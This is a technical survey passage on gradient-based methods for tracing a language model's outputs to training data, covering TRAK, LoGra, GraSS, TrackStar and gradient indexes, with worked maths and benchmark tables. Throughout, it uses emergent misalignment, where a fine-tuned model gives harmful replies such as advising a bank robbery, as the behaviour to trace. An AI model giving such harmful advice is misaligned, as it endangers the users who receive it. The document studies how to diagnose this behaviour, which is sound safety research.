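$$\big|(Pq)\cdot(Pg) - q\cdot g\big| < \varepsilon\,\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert .$$

For 6,000 vectors, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound gives $k \approx 9{,}700$. This is conservative, partly because the bound covers all 18 million pairs. The typical error at that $k$ is only about 0.01 times the product of the two vectors' lengths.

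### Noise in a cosine score

An error that scales with length is awkward for raw dot products. If an unrelated example has a gradient ten times as long as the others, its score also has ten times the noise, and it can land near the top by luck. Cosine scores avoid this. Tadić and colleagues show that the projected cosine has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1-\cos^2(q,g)}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

Projection leaves a cosine of exactly 1 unchanged and adds less than a fifth as much noise to a cosine of 0.9 as to one near zero. It therefore works best for finding near-duplicates. For weakly related pairs, the noise is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.06 at $k = 256$, 0.03 at 1,024 and 0.016 at 4,096.

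One can also project each part of the model separately. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with seven weight matrices (modules) each, or 224 in all. Suppose each module has its own random matrix with 256 rows, so that an example's feature has $224 \times 256 = 57{,}344$ values. The errors of the modules are independent, and their variances add. If module $m$ holds a share $w_m$ of the query gradient's squared length and a share $v_m$ of the training gradient's, the noise in the overall cosine is

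$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{256}}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_m w_m v_m}\,.$$

With equal shares of $1/224$, this comes to $1/\sqrt{57{,}344} \approx 0.004$. Equal shares give the lowest noise when the two gradients divide their squared length among the modules in the same way. If ten modules held half of the squared length of both gradients, the noise would be 0.010, and if a single module held nearly all of it, the noise would go back to 0.06. An investigator can find the shares for a given model by measuring the gradient lengths in each module.

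A true cosine of 0.02 between a training example and the misaligned behaviour is a weak link, but 6,000 weak links in the same direction can move a model a long way. The table is for a hypothetical dataset of 6,000 examples, of which 600 have a true cosine of 0.02 with the query and the rest have a cosine of zero. The investigator selects the 600 examples with the highest projected scores. Selecting 600 at random would find 60 of the linked examples on average.

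| Values kept | Noise | Chance that a true 0.02 comes out negative | Right examples among the top 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 37% | about 95 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 26% | about 140 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 10% | about 245 |
| 57,344 (224 modules) | 0.004 | about one in a million | about 586 |

With 256 values, the ranking is barely better than chance for this purpose, although they would easily find a near-copy of the query. Even at a noise of 0.004, two examples with true cosines of 0.020 and 0.018 come out in the wrong order about 37% of the time if their gradients are roughly perpendicular to each other. Examples with similar gradients swap less often because they share part of their error. These swaps do little harm to a removal test, which deletes a few hundred examples together, but they are a reason to distrust the exact order at the top of a list.

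### How TRAK computes a score

A plain cosine leaves out the inverse Hessian. The best-known method that combines random projection with a correction of that kind is *TRAK*, short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel" (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). It replaces the trained network with a logistic regression, because statisticians have had a good formula for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression since 1981.

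The first step is to linearise. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for an example $z$, and define the model's output as the log-odds

$$f(z,\theta) = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The usual training loss $-\log \pi$ is then exactly $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of logistic regression. Near the final parameters $\theta^\star$, a first-order expansion gives

$$f(z,\theta) \approx f(z,\theta^\star) + \nabla_\theta f(z,\theta^\star)\cdot(\theta-\theta^\star),$$

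which is linear in $\theta$. The network has become a logistic regression in which the input for each example is the gradient of $f$. Only the network is approximated here, since the loss keeps its exact curved shape as a function of $f$. Park and colleagues argue that linearising the loss itself would be too crude. For a language model, they use the sum of the log-odds over the tokens that the model has to predict.

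This regression has as many inputs as the model has parameters, so the second step projects them down to $k$ dimensions. Each example gets the feature $h_i = P\,\nabla_\theta f(z_i,\theta^\star)$, and the query gets $h_q$ from the same matrix. The overall scale of $P$ doesn't matter because it cancels in the next step.

The third step applies the deletion formula. For one trained model, the score of example $i$ is

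$$\tau_i = h_q^\top\Big(\sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i\;(1-\pi_i).$$

A positive score means that training on the example raised $f$ for the query. For a misaligned reply, this means that training on the example made the reply more likely.

When $k$ is smaller than the number of training examples, there are many ways to write the query feature $h_q$ as a weighted sum of the training features. The product of the first three factors, $h_q^\top(\sum_j h_jh_j^\top)^{-1}h_i$, is the weight of example $i$ in the sum whose squared weights have the smallest total. Suppose ten training examples have the feature $(1,0)$, one has $(0,1)$, and the query feature is $(1,1)$. A plain dot product gives all eleven a score of 1. The matrix $\sum_j h_jh_j^\top$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so the product gives each of the ten copies 0.1 and the single example 1. The lower score is sensible as an estimate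 of the effect of deleting one copy, because nine remain.

The factor $1-\pi_i$ measures how much the model still has to learn from the example. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-\pi_i)$ times the gradient of $f$, so an example whose correct answer the model already gives 99% probability has one fiftieth the weight of an example at 50%.

Park and colleagues removed each factor in turn on a small image task, telling cats from dogs. The full score had an LDS of 0.499. Without $1-\pi_i$ it fell to 0.391, and without the inverse matrix to 0.056, so the inverse contributed most. They also simplified the textbook formula by leaving out a weighting by $\pi(1-\pi)$ inside the matrix, because it lowered the LDS, and a denominator that corrects for unusually influential points, because it made no difference.

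The fourth step deals with the randomness of training, which no property of the data explains. TRAK trains $M$ models, each on a random subset such as half of the data, and averages:

$$\tau_i = S\left(\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M h_{q,m}^\top\Big(\sum_j h_{j,m}h_{j,m}^\top\Big)^{-1}h_{i,m}\Big]\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(1-\pi_{i,m})\Big]\right).$$

Each model also gets a fresh random matrix, so some of the projection noise averages out. Averaging the two brackets separately worked better than averaging their product (0.499 against 0.416). Averaging takes a lot of computation because it needs $M$ training runs, but saved checkpoints can replace most of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

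The last step, $S$, is soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. It assumes that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction. This step is optional, and it helped on image tasks with many classes but not on the two-class tasks.

### Projection and the inverse

The guarantee about inner products does not cover a score with an inverse matrix in the middle. Projection changes the matrix as well as the gradients, and a small change to a matrix can greatly change its inverse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, prove that without damping, projection preserves the scores only if it maps no nonzero vector in the span of the training gradients to zero. This requires $k$ to be at least the dimension of that span, which for a large model is usually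 about the number of training examples. For smaller $k$, no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients. TRAK uses a much smaller $k$, such as 4,000 for a question-answering task with 50,000 examples.

With damping $\lambda$, the requirement is much milder. The projection dimension then has to grow in proportion to the effective dimension

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda},$$

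where $\sigma_j$ is the curvature along the $j$-th direction, and in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of size $\varepsilon$. A direction with curvature well above $\lambda$ counts as nearly 1, and one well below it as nearly 0. If 6,000 directions had curvatures $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, and $\lambda$ were 0.01, the effective dimension would be about 410. There is one more error to reckon with. A query gradient usually has a part that is perpendicular to every training gradient. This part has no effect on the exact score, but projection lets some of it leak in. The leak also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

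TRAK does not necessarily work best with a $k$ as large as the dataset. If the training gradients are all linearly independent and the query is itself a training example, the exact undamped score is zero for every other example, so it can't show what else contributed. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that the LDS first rose and then fell as they raised $k$. They suspect that a small $k$ acts as a kind of regularisation, as damping does. The best $k$ was higher when they averaged more models. For a plain cosine, a larger $k$ is generally more faithful, but when the score includes an inverse, the investigator has to choose $k$ and $\lambda$ together and check the choice by retraining.

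### The cost of projecting a complete gradient

For a model with 300 million parameters and $k = 1{,}024$, the random matrix would take more than 1 TB, as Park and colleagues note, so their program never stores it. A pseudo-random generator produces the entries during the multiplication and repeats the same ones for every gradient, so all examples go through the same matrix and the result is reproducible. The program splits the gradient into about a hundred blocks, projects them in parallel on the graphics processor and adds up the partial results. Memory traffic is then limited to reading the gradient and writing $k$ numbers. This method ran more than 200 times as fast as building the matrix one block at a time.

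That solves the storage problem, but a dense projection still takes $kp$ multiplications per example, or about $3.3\times10^{13}$ with 8 billion parameters and $k = 4{,}096$. Computing the gradient takes roughly three multiplications per parameter for each token, or 900 per parameter for a 300-token answer. The projection takes 4,096 per parameter, over four times as many. Projecting module by module, with 256 rows per module, reduces this to 256 multiplications per parameter and gives the noise level of a much longer feature. But the program still has to generate some two trillion random entries per example, and it has to build each example's complete 16 GB gradient separately before compressing it. Ordinary training never builds these separate gradients, because it adds up the gradients of a whole batch as it goes.

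*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster transform that uses a structured matrix, so the number of operations grows as $p\log p$ instead of $kp$. It credits the transform to TRAK's released code, although Park and colleagues describe a dense matrix. The transform would cut the arithmetic in the example above roughly a hundredfold, but it still needs the complete gradient as input. LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, avoids building that gradient by projecting inside each layer.

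Another option is to shrink $p$, as Xia and colleagues did by projecting only adapter gradients. Khaddaj and colleagues ran TRAK on smaller image classifiers and used the scores to predict the behaviour of the largest one. On ImageNet, using classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. It is unclear whether this would hold for emergent misalignment, since a much smaller language model may not learn the same broad behaviour from the same data.

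### Selecting components instead of projecting them

Random projection treats every parameter alike. If some weight matrices are more informative than others, one could instead keep the gradients of only a few. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the two approaches on OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and public training data. The model's gradient has 113 components: seven weight matrices in each of 16 layers, plus the word embeddings.

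The test used 988 examples from the model's fine-tuning data, each paraphrased by GPT-4o mini. It compared each paraphrase's gradient with the gradients of five candidates: the original example and the four training examples that shared the most words with it. The method succeeded if the original had the highest cosine similarity, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In a harder version, the query was the paraphrased question with the model's own new answer.

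A greedy search then built a subset of components, adding at each step the one that raised the accuracy most. This takes little computing because the dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their parts, so the program only has to store one number per component and pair.

| Gradient used | Paraphrased examples | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
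| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Greedy subset | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

The best subset for the paraphrases held less than 5% of the parameters. As the theory predicts, random projection to 1% of the original length reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly, with a similarity of at least 0.999 on the paraphrases. Projection therefore could not improve on the full gradient where the full gradient did badly. In the harder version, the most useful single components were each layer's feed-forward matrices, which scored about 0.25, while the attention layers' value matrices did no better than guessing.

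The subset also took much less compute, about 4 hours on H100 graphics processors against more than 900 for the projections. Hinterleitner and colleagues estimate that storing the gradients between runs would have cut the 900 hours to about 300. But 1% of 1.2 billion is 12 million values, some 3,000 times as many as TRAK kept for its language models, and a 5% version took 765 of the hours. Projecting to a few thousand values should take far less time, so the comparison overstates the compute that projection normally needs.

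The accuracy gains also need some discounting. On the paraphrases, the gain from 0.993 to 0.998 is about five examples out of 988. In the harder version the gain is large, but the search picked components by their accuracy on the same queries used to score it, which inflates the result.

A bigger difficulty is that the test measures only retrieval, since nobody deleted examples and retrained the model to see what changed. Hinterleitner and colleagues defend the test as a minimum requirement. They argue that a paraphrase should change the model much as its original does, so a method that cannot find the original cannot be trusted to rank influence. This is persuasive for the paraphrases, where every method did well, but less so for the model's own answers. The model learned from far more than these 988 examples, and its answer to a reworded question may owe more to other examples than to the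 one the question was based on. If so, low accuracy would not indicate a fault in the gradient.

The gap is wider for emergent misalignment, where a component that is good at recognising a reworded question could be the wrong one to keep for tracing an answer like "rob a bank" to a training example about condensation on a dashboard. Park and colleagues found the same gap when tracing facts learned by a 300-million-parameter language model. A keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding the training passages that stated a fact. But deleting the passages TRAK ranked highest and retraining cut the model's accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the passages the keyword search ranked highest.

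## Projecting inside each layer: LoGra and its successors

Each layer's gradient is a sum of products of much shorter vectors. LoGra (Choe et al.) compresses these vectors before multiplying them, so it can avoid computing the full gradient.

### Compressing the vectors before multiplying them

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix. One token's gradient for such a layer is again $\delta x^\top$, the product of the backward signal $\delta$ and the input $x$. For an example of $T$ tokens, the gradients add up:

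$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, x_t^\top .$$

Ordinary training already computes every $x_t$ in the forward pass and every $\delta_t$ in the backward pass, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

LoGra draws two random matrices for the layer. $P_i$ has $k_i$ rows and a column for each input, and $P_o$ has $k_o$ rows and a column for each output. Multiplying $G$ by one on each side gives

$$P_o\, G\, P_i^\top = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_o\delta_t)(P_i x_t)^\top .$$

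Only the left side requires computing the full gradient. The result is a $k_o \times k_i$ matrix whose $k = k_i k_o$ entries are the layer's gradient feature. For language models, Choe and colleagues used 64 rows in each random matrix, which gave 4,096 numbers per layer.

As an example, take a layer with four inputs and three outputs, and a text of two tokens:

$$x_1 = (1,2,0,1),\quad \delta_1 = (1,0,-1),\qquad x_2 = (0,1,1,-1),\quad \delta_2 = (2,1,0).$$

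Let the random matrices have two rows each (leaving out a constant scale factor):

$$P_i = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&-1&1\\ 1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_o = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&1\\ 1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The projected inputs are $(4,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the projected backward signals are $(0,2)$ and $(1,3)$. Multiplying each pair and adding gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\5&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

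The long way round builds the full gradient,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&4&2&-1\\0&1&1&-1\\-1&-2&0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and then multiplies by $P_o$ and $P_i^\top$, which gives the same four numbers.

The two-sided projection can be noisier than a dense random projection. For two single-token gradients, the true dot product is $(x\cdot x')(\delta\cdot\delta')$, and LoGra estimates each bracket from 64 random rows. If the inputs are unrelated and the backward signals are too, the error is about 1/64 of the product of the gradients' lengths, the same as for a dense projection to 4,096 values. If the inputs have a cosine of 0.8 and the backward signals are unrelated, the true dot product is zero, but the error is about 0.10 on the same scale, more than six times that of the dense projection, because the large first bracket multiplies the noise in the second. Real gradients sum over many different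 tokens, which reduces the problem, and the errors of separate layers partly average out.

### The saving in memory and arithmetic

For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a dense random matrix with 4,096 rows would have about 69 billion entries, while LoGra's two matrices have a total of 524,288. For a layer with $p$ parameters, the number of entries falls from order $pk$ to order $\sqrt{pk}$. For an 8-billion-parameter model and $k$ of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues put LoGra's matrices at about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for the dense matrix. TRAK never stores the dense matrix, but it still has to multiply by all of its entries.

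LoGra saves less arithmetic than these figures suggest, because it projects the vectors of every token, while a dense projection runs once per example. For an answer of 300 tokens, LoGra takes about 160 million multiplications in this layer, about 430 times fewer than the 69 billion for the dense projection. The forward and backward passes take about 15 billion, so LoGra adds only about 1% to the work.

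LoGra also allows larger batches. Choe and colleagues used A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Sixteen full gradients in half precision would take up 256 GB, but with LoGra, a batch of 16 sequences fitted on one GPU.

### An add-on layer that trains nothing

Choe and colleagues implement the projection as a small extra layer beside each weight matrix. The layer's output becomes

$$Wx + P_o^\top\, C\, P_i\, x .$$

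$P_i$ is the encoder, which shortens the input. $C$ is the bottleneck, a matrix of $k_o$ by $k_i$ zeros. $P_o^\top$ is the decoder, which brings the result back to full length. Because $C$ is zero, the add-on contributes nothing to the output, and the model behaves exactly as before. The loss still has a gradient with respect to $C$, though. A small change $\Delta C$ changes the combined weight matrix by $P_o^\top \Delta C P_i$, so by the same argument as for an adapter,

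$$\nabla_C\, \ell = P_o\, G\, P_i^\top .$$

This is the feature from the formula above, so any deep-learning framework that can compute per-example gradients for an ordinary small layer can compute LoGra's features.

LoGra's add-on is shaped like a LoRA adapter with an extra matrix, the bottleneck, in the middle. LoRA trains its two matrices, which changes the model, whereas LoGra keeps all three of its matrices at their initial values and records only the gradient of the bottleneck. For this weight matrix, that gradient has 4,096 entries, compared with 524,288 for a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

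The add-on needs no training, so LoGra works on models that never had an adapter. Tracing the behaviour of a fully fine-tuned model that has become misaligned therefore doesn't require a stand-in adapter. LoGra can also trace behaviour to pretraining data, while DataInf and LESS apply only to adapter fine-tuning, as Choe and colleagues point out. Kim's objection about rescaled factors doesn't apply to LoGra, because $G$ is the gradient of the combined weight matrix and doesn't depend on an adapter's split into $A$ and $B$.

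If fine-tuning trained an adapter, however, $G$ includes directions in which the adapter could not move the weights. An investigator can instead apply LoGra to $A$ and $B$, since each is a linear layer. At rank one, the gradient of $A$ is a single row and the gradient of $B$ is a single column, so each has only one side to compress.

The software that Choe and colleagues released, LogIX, attaches to a user's existing training code and collects the features as it runs. Their sample code covers only the feed-forward matrices. Anyone who copies it unchanged will ignore the attention matrices, and Choe and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a subset of layers doesn't capture an example's overall influence. (In the retrieval test by Hinterleitner and colleagues, feed-forward matrices were at least the most useful single components.)

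### Random rows or principal components

The rows of $P_i$ and $P_o$ can be random, and the only justification is then that random projection roughly preserves inner products. Choe and colleagues also tried choosing the rows from the data, motivated by the damping in the inverse Hessian.

Let $e_j$ be the eigenvectors of the Hessian $H$, the directions in which its curvature takes the separate values $\sigma_j$. Write the training gradient as $g = \sum_j c_j\sqrt{\sigma_j}\,e_j$ and the query gradient as $q = \sum_j a_j\sqrt{\sigma_j}\,e_j$. The damped influence score is then

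$$q^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}\, a_j c_j .$$

If $H$ is the average outer product of the training gradients, $c_j^2$ averages about 1 in every direction, so all directions would matter about equally without damping. Damping gives a direction a weight of 0.91 if its curvature is ten times $\lambda$, and 0.09 if its curvature is a tenth of $\lambda$. A projection that drops the directions of small curvature should therefore lose little.

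To find the large directions, Choe and colleagues used the two small matrices from which K-FAC builds a layer's Hessian. One is the average outer product of the layer's inputs with themselves, and the other is the same average for its backward signals. They took the top 128 eigenvectors of each as the rows of $P_i$ and $P_o$, which amounts to a principal component analysis (PCA) of the inputs and of the backward signals. This selection is only approximate, because under K-FAC the curvature of a combined direction is the product of an input eigenvalue and an output eigenvalue. If the input eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the output eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1, keeping two of each retains a direction of curvature $1\times5$ and drops one of curvature $100\times1$.

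PCA rows gave more accurate scores than random rows on two small image classifiers but less accurate scores on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect the cause is their version of K-FAC, which they adapted from one designed for simple networks that don't apply the same weights to every token. They used random rows for all their large language models.

The damping argument is weaker for misalignment because it assumes that query gradients follow the same distribution as training gradients. Choe and colleagues justify this by taking their queries from the model's own output. But after fine-tuning on car advice, a reply about robbing a bank is very unlike the training data. Its gradient could have a large component $a_j$ in a direction where the training gradients are mostly small. Damping would shrink that component's contribution, but PCA rows could remove it altogether. Random rows mix all directions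 together, so they don't single out such directions for removal.

### The speed test

Choe and colleagues used a single A100 to run LoGra and EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a billion tokens of web text as the training data. TRAK and another projection method ran out of memory on models of this size. EK-FAC recomputed the training gradients for every batch of queries, while LoGra read its saved features from disk.

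| Method | Queries per batch | Pairs scored per second | GPU memory | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 12.2 | 75 GB | 89 GB |
| LoGra | 4 | 1,600 | 14 GB | 3.5 TB |
| LoGra | 256 | 79,000 | 15 GB | 3.5 TB |

The headline speedup of almost 6,500 times (79,000 versus 12.2) depends on processing 256 queries at once. With four queries, LoGra was 131 times as fast. It reads the same 3.5 TB from disk for both batch sizes, and the extra dot products take little time.

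LoGra also has to compute the features first, which took about 59 hours for the billion tokens at 4,696 tokens per second. Scoring 256 queries against them takes under two hours, compared with 11,300 hours for EK-FAC. Even including the time to compute the features, LoGra is more than 180 times as fast for the first batch of queries.

The 3.5 TB comes to about 1.8 MB per sequence, roughly 9,000 times less than a full gradient. For a bad-advice dataset of 6,000 examples, 96 TB of gradients would become about 11 GB of features. If each example had 300 tokens, computing the features at the same speed would take about six minutes, and scoring 256 queries would take about 20 seconds.

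The score needs an inverse Hessian for each layer, which limits how large $k$ can be in practice. With $k$ = 4,096, the projected Fisher matrix has 16.8 million entries, few enough to compute and invert directly, so LoGra doesn't need the K-FAC assumptions at this stage. Using 256 rows per side instead of 64 would raise $k$ to 65,536 and the matrix to 4.3 billion entries per layer, as Hu and colleagues calculate in *GraSS*.

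### GraSS and FactGraSS

GraSS, from 2025, uses the fact that the gradient of a single example is often full of zeros. The common activation function ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and the zeros carry over into the gradient. Summing over a batch fills them in, because each example has its zeros in different places. A dense projection processes every entry, including the zeros. A sparse projection multiplies each nonzero entry by a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen position of the output, so its running time doesn't depend on $k$.

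The amount of computation still grows with the length of the gradient, so GraSS shortens the gradient before projecting it, using a mask that keeps only some of the entries. The simplest mask is random. Hu and colleagues also tried a learned mask, trained to keep the dot-product scores as close as possible to those of the full gradients, with a penalty on the number of entries kept.

Their test on a small music-generating model shows the trade. They compressed its gradients to 8,192 values in four ways and measured the time and the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

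| Method | Time | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's fast transform | 270 s | 0.401 |
| Sparse projection | 21 s | 0.386 |
| Random mask, then sparse projection (GraSS) | 2.7 s | 0.341 |
| Random mask only | 0.5 s | 0.147 |

GraSS was about a hundred times as fast as TRAK's transform but scored 15% lower. The mask alone was even faster but lost most of the accuracy. On GPT-2, though, a random mask alone did as well as any other method (0.239 at 4,096 values per layer, against 0.234 for LoGra). Hu and colleagues can't explain why random masks work as well as they do and leave the theory to future work.

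GraSS needs the finished gradient, so it loses LoGra's main advantage. Using the sparse projection inside LoGra doesn't help either, because that projection is slow on a graphics processor when the output is short, as LoGra's 64 values are. In the GPT-2 test, this combination took 137 seconds, compared with 22 for LoGra.

FactGraSS avoids both problems in three steps. It applies a random mask to each token's input $x_t$ and backward signal $\delta_t$, keeping 128 entries of each. It then takes the outer product of the two shortened vectors for each token and sums over tokens, which gives a 128 by 128 piece of the gradient. Finally, it uses the sparse projection to reduce these 16,384 numbers to 4,096. On GPT-2, this took 6.3 seconds, and the LDS was as good as LoGra's.

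FactGraSS needs about 16,000 multiplications per token for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while LoGra needs more than 500,000. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 4,096 values per layer, FactGraSS compressed 73,811 tokens per second and LoGra 26,863, so FactGraSS was 2.7 times as fast. The speedup is much smaller than the saving in arithmetic because graphics processors handle dense multiplication very efficiently.

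FactGraSS's speed gain shrinks to 18% once the rest of the work is included. Computing and saving the features, including the forward and backward passes, ran at 8,681 tokens per second with FactGraSS and 7,367 with LoGra. (Both are faster than in Choe and colleagues' test, but Hu and colleagues used a newer processor.) LoGra's compression took about 27% of the total time, so even a compression method that took no time would make the process only about 40% faster. For a dataset of 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each, FactGraSS would save less than a minute.

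That small gain comes with a risk. Keeping 128 of 4,096 entries on each side retains one gradient entry in 1,024 for such a matrix. A random projection mixes all the entries, so each one affects the result, but a mask drops most of them. If two gradients agree mainly in a few unusually large entries, a mask will probably miss the agreement. These experiments did not test FactGraSS on emergent misalignment, and the gap between the music model and GPT-2 makes it hard to guess how well it would do. It can also be hard to run. Quirke and colleagues left GraSS out of their software tests because its custom code was incompatible with their version of CUDA, the software layer for Nvidia processors.

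### TrackStar

LoGra and FactGraSS both make the features cheaper. TrackStar mostly changes what goes into them. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built it to trace an 8-billion-parameter model's factual statements to any of the 365 million web passages in its pretraining data. They turn each example $z$ into the vector

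$$\bar h(z) = \frac{h(z)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert},\qquad h(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

and score a training example against a query by the dot product of their two vectors.

The calculation starts with the gradient of the ordinary loss instead of TRAK's log-odds. TRAK multiplies an example's score by $1-\pi$, where for a text $\pi$ is the probability averaged over all the tokens. Chang and colleagues tested this on finding training sentences that stated a given fact. When they applied the factor this way instead of token by token, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant sentence) fell from 0.122 to 0.001. The gradient of the loss already includes the correct factor for every token.

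The next step divides each gradient entry by $\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the optimiser's running estimate of that entry's average square. Some parameters have large gradients on almost every example, and without this correction they would dominate the scores. The division also imitates the step the optimiser would take, as LESS does with Adam. It has to happen before the projection, because the projection mixes the parameters.

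This division acts on the entries of the full gradient, which LoGra's shortcut avoids building. Chang and colleagues could still combine the two because they trained their model with Adafactor, an optimiser that saves memory by storing only one value per row and one per column of each weight matrix. Dividing by these values amounts to rescaling $\delta_t$ and $x_t$ separately, which a program can do before the projection. Adam stores a separate value for every entry, so a program using Adam's values has to build each layer's gradient in full, one layer at a time, and divide it before compressing.

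$P$ is the same two-sided projection that LoGra uses. Chang and colleagues credit it to TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020), so LoGra's contribution was the add-on layer and the PCA rows more than the formula. TrackStar groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four, joins the attention matrices in each block, does the same with the feed-forward matrices, and projects each of the 16 resulting groups to 64 by 64 values. The full feature has 65,536 numbers, compared with more than 900,000 if each of a Llama model's 224 matrices had 4,096. The version of TrackStar in Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, projects each weight matrix separately, and their accuracy test kept 1,024 values per matrix.

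$R$ stands in for the Hessian and is built from the outer products of the projected gradients, with a separate block for each of the 16 groups. Multiplying both the query and training gradients by $R^{-1/2}$ gives the same dot product as putting $R^{-1}$ between them, and each corrected vector can then be scaled to length 1. This scaling turns the score into a cosine, and it made the biggest difference in Chang and colleagues' tests. Choe and colleagues do much the same by dividing each score by the square root of the training example's influence on itself.

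### Removing what the queries have in common

The most distinctive part of TrackStar is the way it builds $R$. Every query in the fact-tracing test followed a template such as "is located in the following country", and with an ordinary Hessian the top results were often passages that resembled the template. So Chang and colleagues mixed two matrices, one from the training gradients and one from the query gradients:

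$$R = \mu R_{\text{query}} + (1-\mu) R_{\text{train}} .$$

Suppose a feature has two entries, one for the template and one for the fact. The average squared value is 1 in both entries for the training gradients, but 100 in the template entry and 1 in the fact entry for the queries. A query of $(10, 1)$ then has a cosine of 0.995 with a passage that matches only the template, $(1,0)$, and 0.10 with a passage that matches only the fact, $(0,1)$. With $\mu = 0.9$, $R$ has 90.1 and 1 on its diagonal, and the two cosines become 0.73 and 0.69. A passage that matches both now scores higher than one that matches only the template.

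Chang and colleagues chose $\mu$ so that the correction reduced about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. This required $\mu = 0.90$ for a set of Wikipedia sentences and $\mu = 0.99$ for the full web data. For their other tasks, such as arithmetic and story writing, they used only the training matrix, because the right number of directions to reduce depends on the task and is partly a matter of judgement.

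The mixture could do harm in tracing emergent misalignment. The fact queries share a template that nobody wants to trace, and each one asks about a different fact. But misaligned replies to unrelated questions share the misalignment, so a matrix built from them would suppress what the investigator is looking for. Chang and colleagues note that $R_{\text{query}}$ can be built from any examples of the irrelevant content, not just the queries. Harmless replies to the same questions would be a natural choice, because they share the format and topics of the bad replies without the misalignment. Paulo and colleagues' weighting gives good and bad replies opposite signs, which is meant to subtract out the content they share.

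## Storing the features once and querying them many times

A gradient feature depends on the training example and the model, not on the query, so a program can compute the features once and reuse them for every query. It runs each training example through the model, compresses the gradient with random matrices, and saves the result to disk as one row of an index. For each query, it computes the query's gradient, compresses it with the same matrices, and searches the index for the rows with the highest dot product or cosine similarity.

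### The size of an index

The table assumes a model with 224 weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and two bytes per number. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has the same number of matrices, but its feed-forward matrices are larger.

| What the index keeps | One example | 6,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 7.5 GB | 45 TB | 7,500 TB |
| Adapter gradient, rank 32 | 117 MB | 0.7 TB | 117 TB |
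| Adapter gradient, rank 1 | 3.7 MB | 22 GB | 3.7 TB |
| 4,096 projected values per matrix | 1.8 MB | 11 GB | 1.8 TB |
| 256 projected values per matrix | 115 KB | 0.7 GB | 115 GB |

(The earlier estimates for adapters were about twice as large because they spread all 8 billion parameters over matrices of this shape, which takes 477 of them.)

With 256 values per matrix, the index for a bad-advice dataset fits in a laptop's memory. The index for a million examples fits on one drive and takes 23 seconds to read at 5 GB per second. Rank-1 adapter gradients take 32 times as much space, which is manageable for 6,000 examples but awkward for a million. LoGra's index for a billion tokens of web text took 3.5 TB because it kept 4,096 values per matrix.

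The attribution library *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can also store an exact gradient in less space by saving each token's input and backward signal, the vectors that LoGra compresses, instead of the finished matrix. For a text of $T$ tokens, this takes $T(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ numbers instead of $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it saves space when the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens. A 300-token answer needs about a seventh of the space, which would reduce the 45 TB in the table to 6.6 TB with no loss of accuracy.

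Storing the vectors separately can save space, but it makes the search slower because every token of one example must be compared with every token of the other. For two 300-token answers, that is 90,000 pairs and about 44 times the arithmetic of a single dot product between finished matrices. For each layer, the library estimates which form needs fewer resources and uses that one. After projection to 16 by 16 values, the separate vectors take less space only for texts of fewer than eight tokens, so a compressed index should store the finished matrices.

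### When an index pays

The alternative is to score on the fly, with a fresh pass through the training set for each round of questions. Suppose that one such pass takes time $S$, that building an index takes $P$, and that answering one round of questions from the index takes $L$. After $n$ rounds, the index has cost $P+nL$ and scoring on the fly has cost $nS$, so the index is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{P}{S-L}.$$

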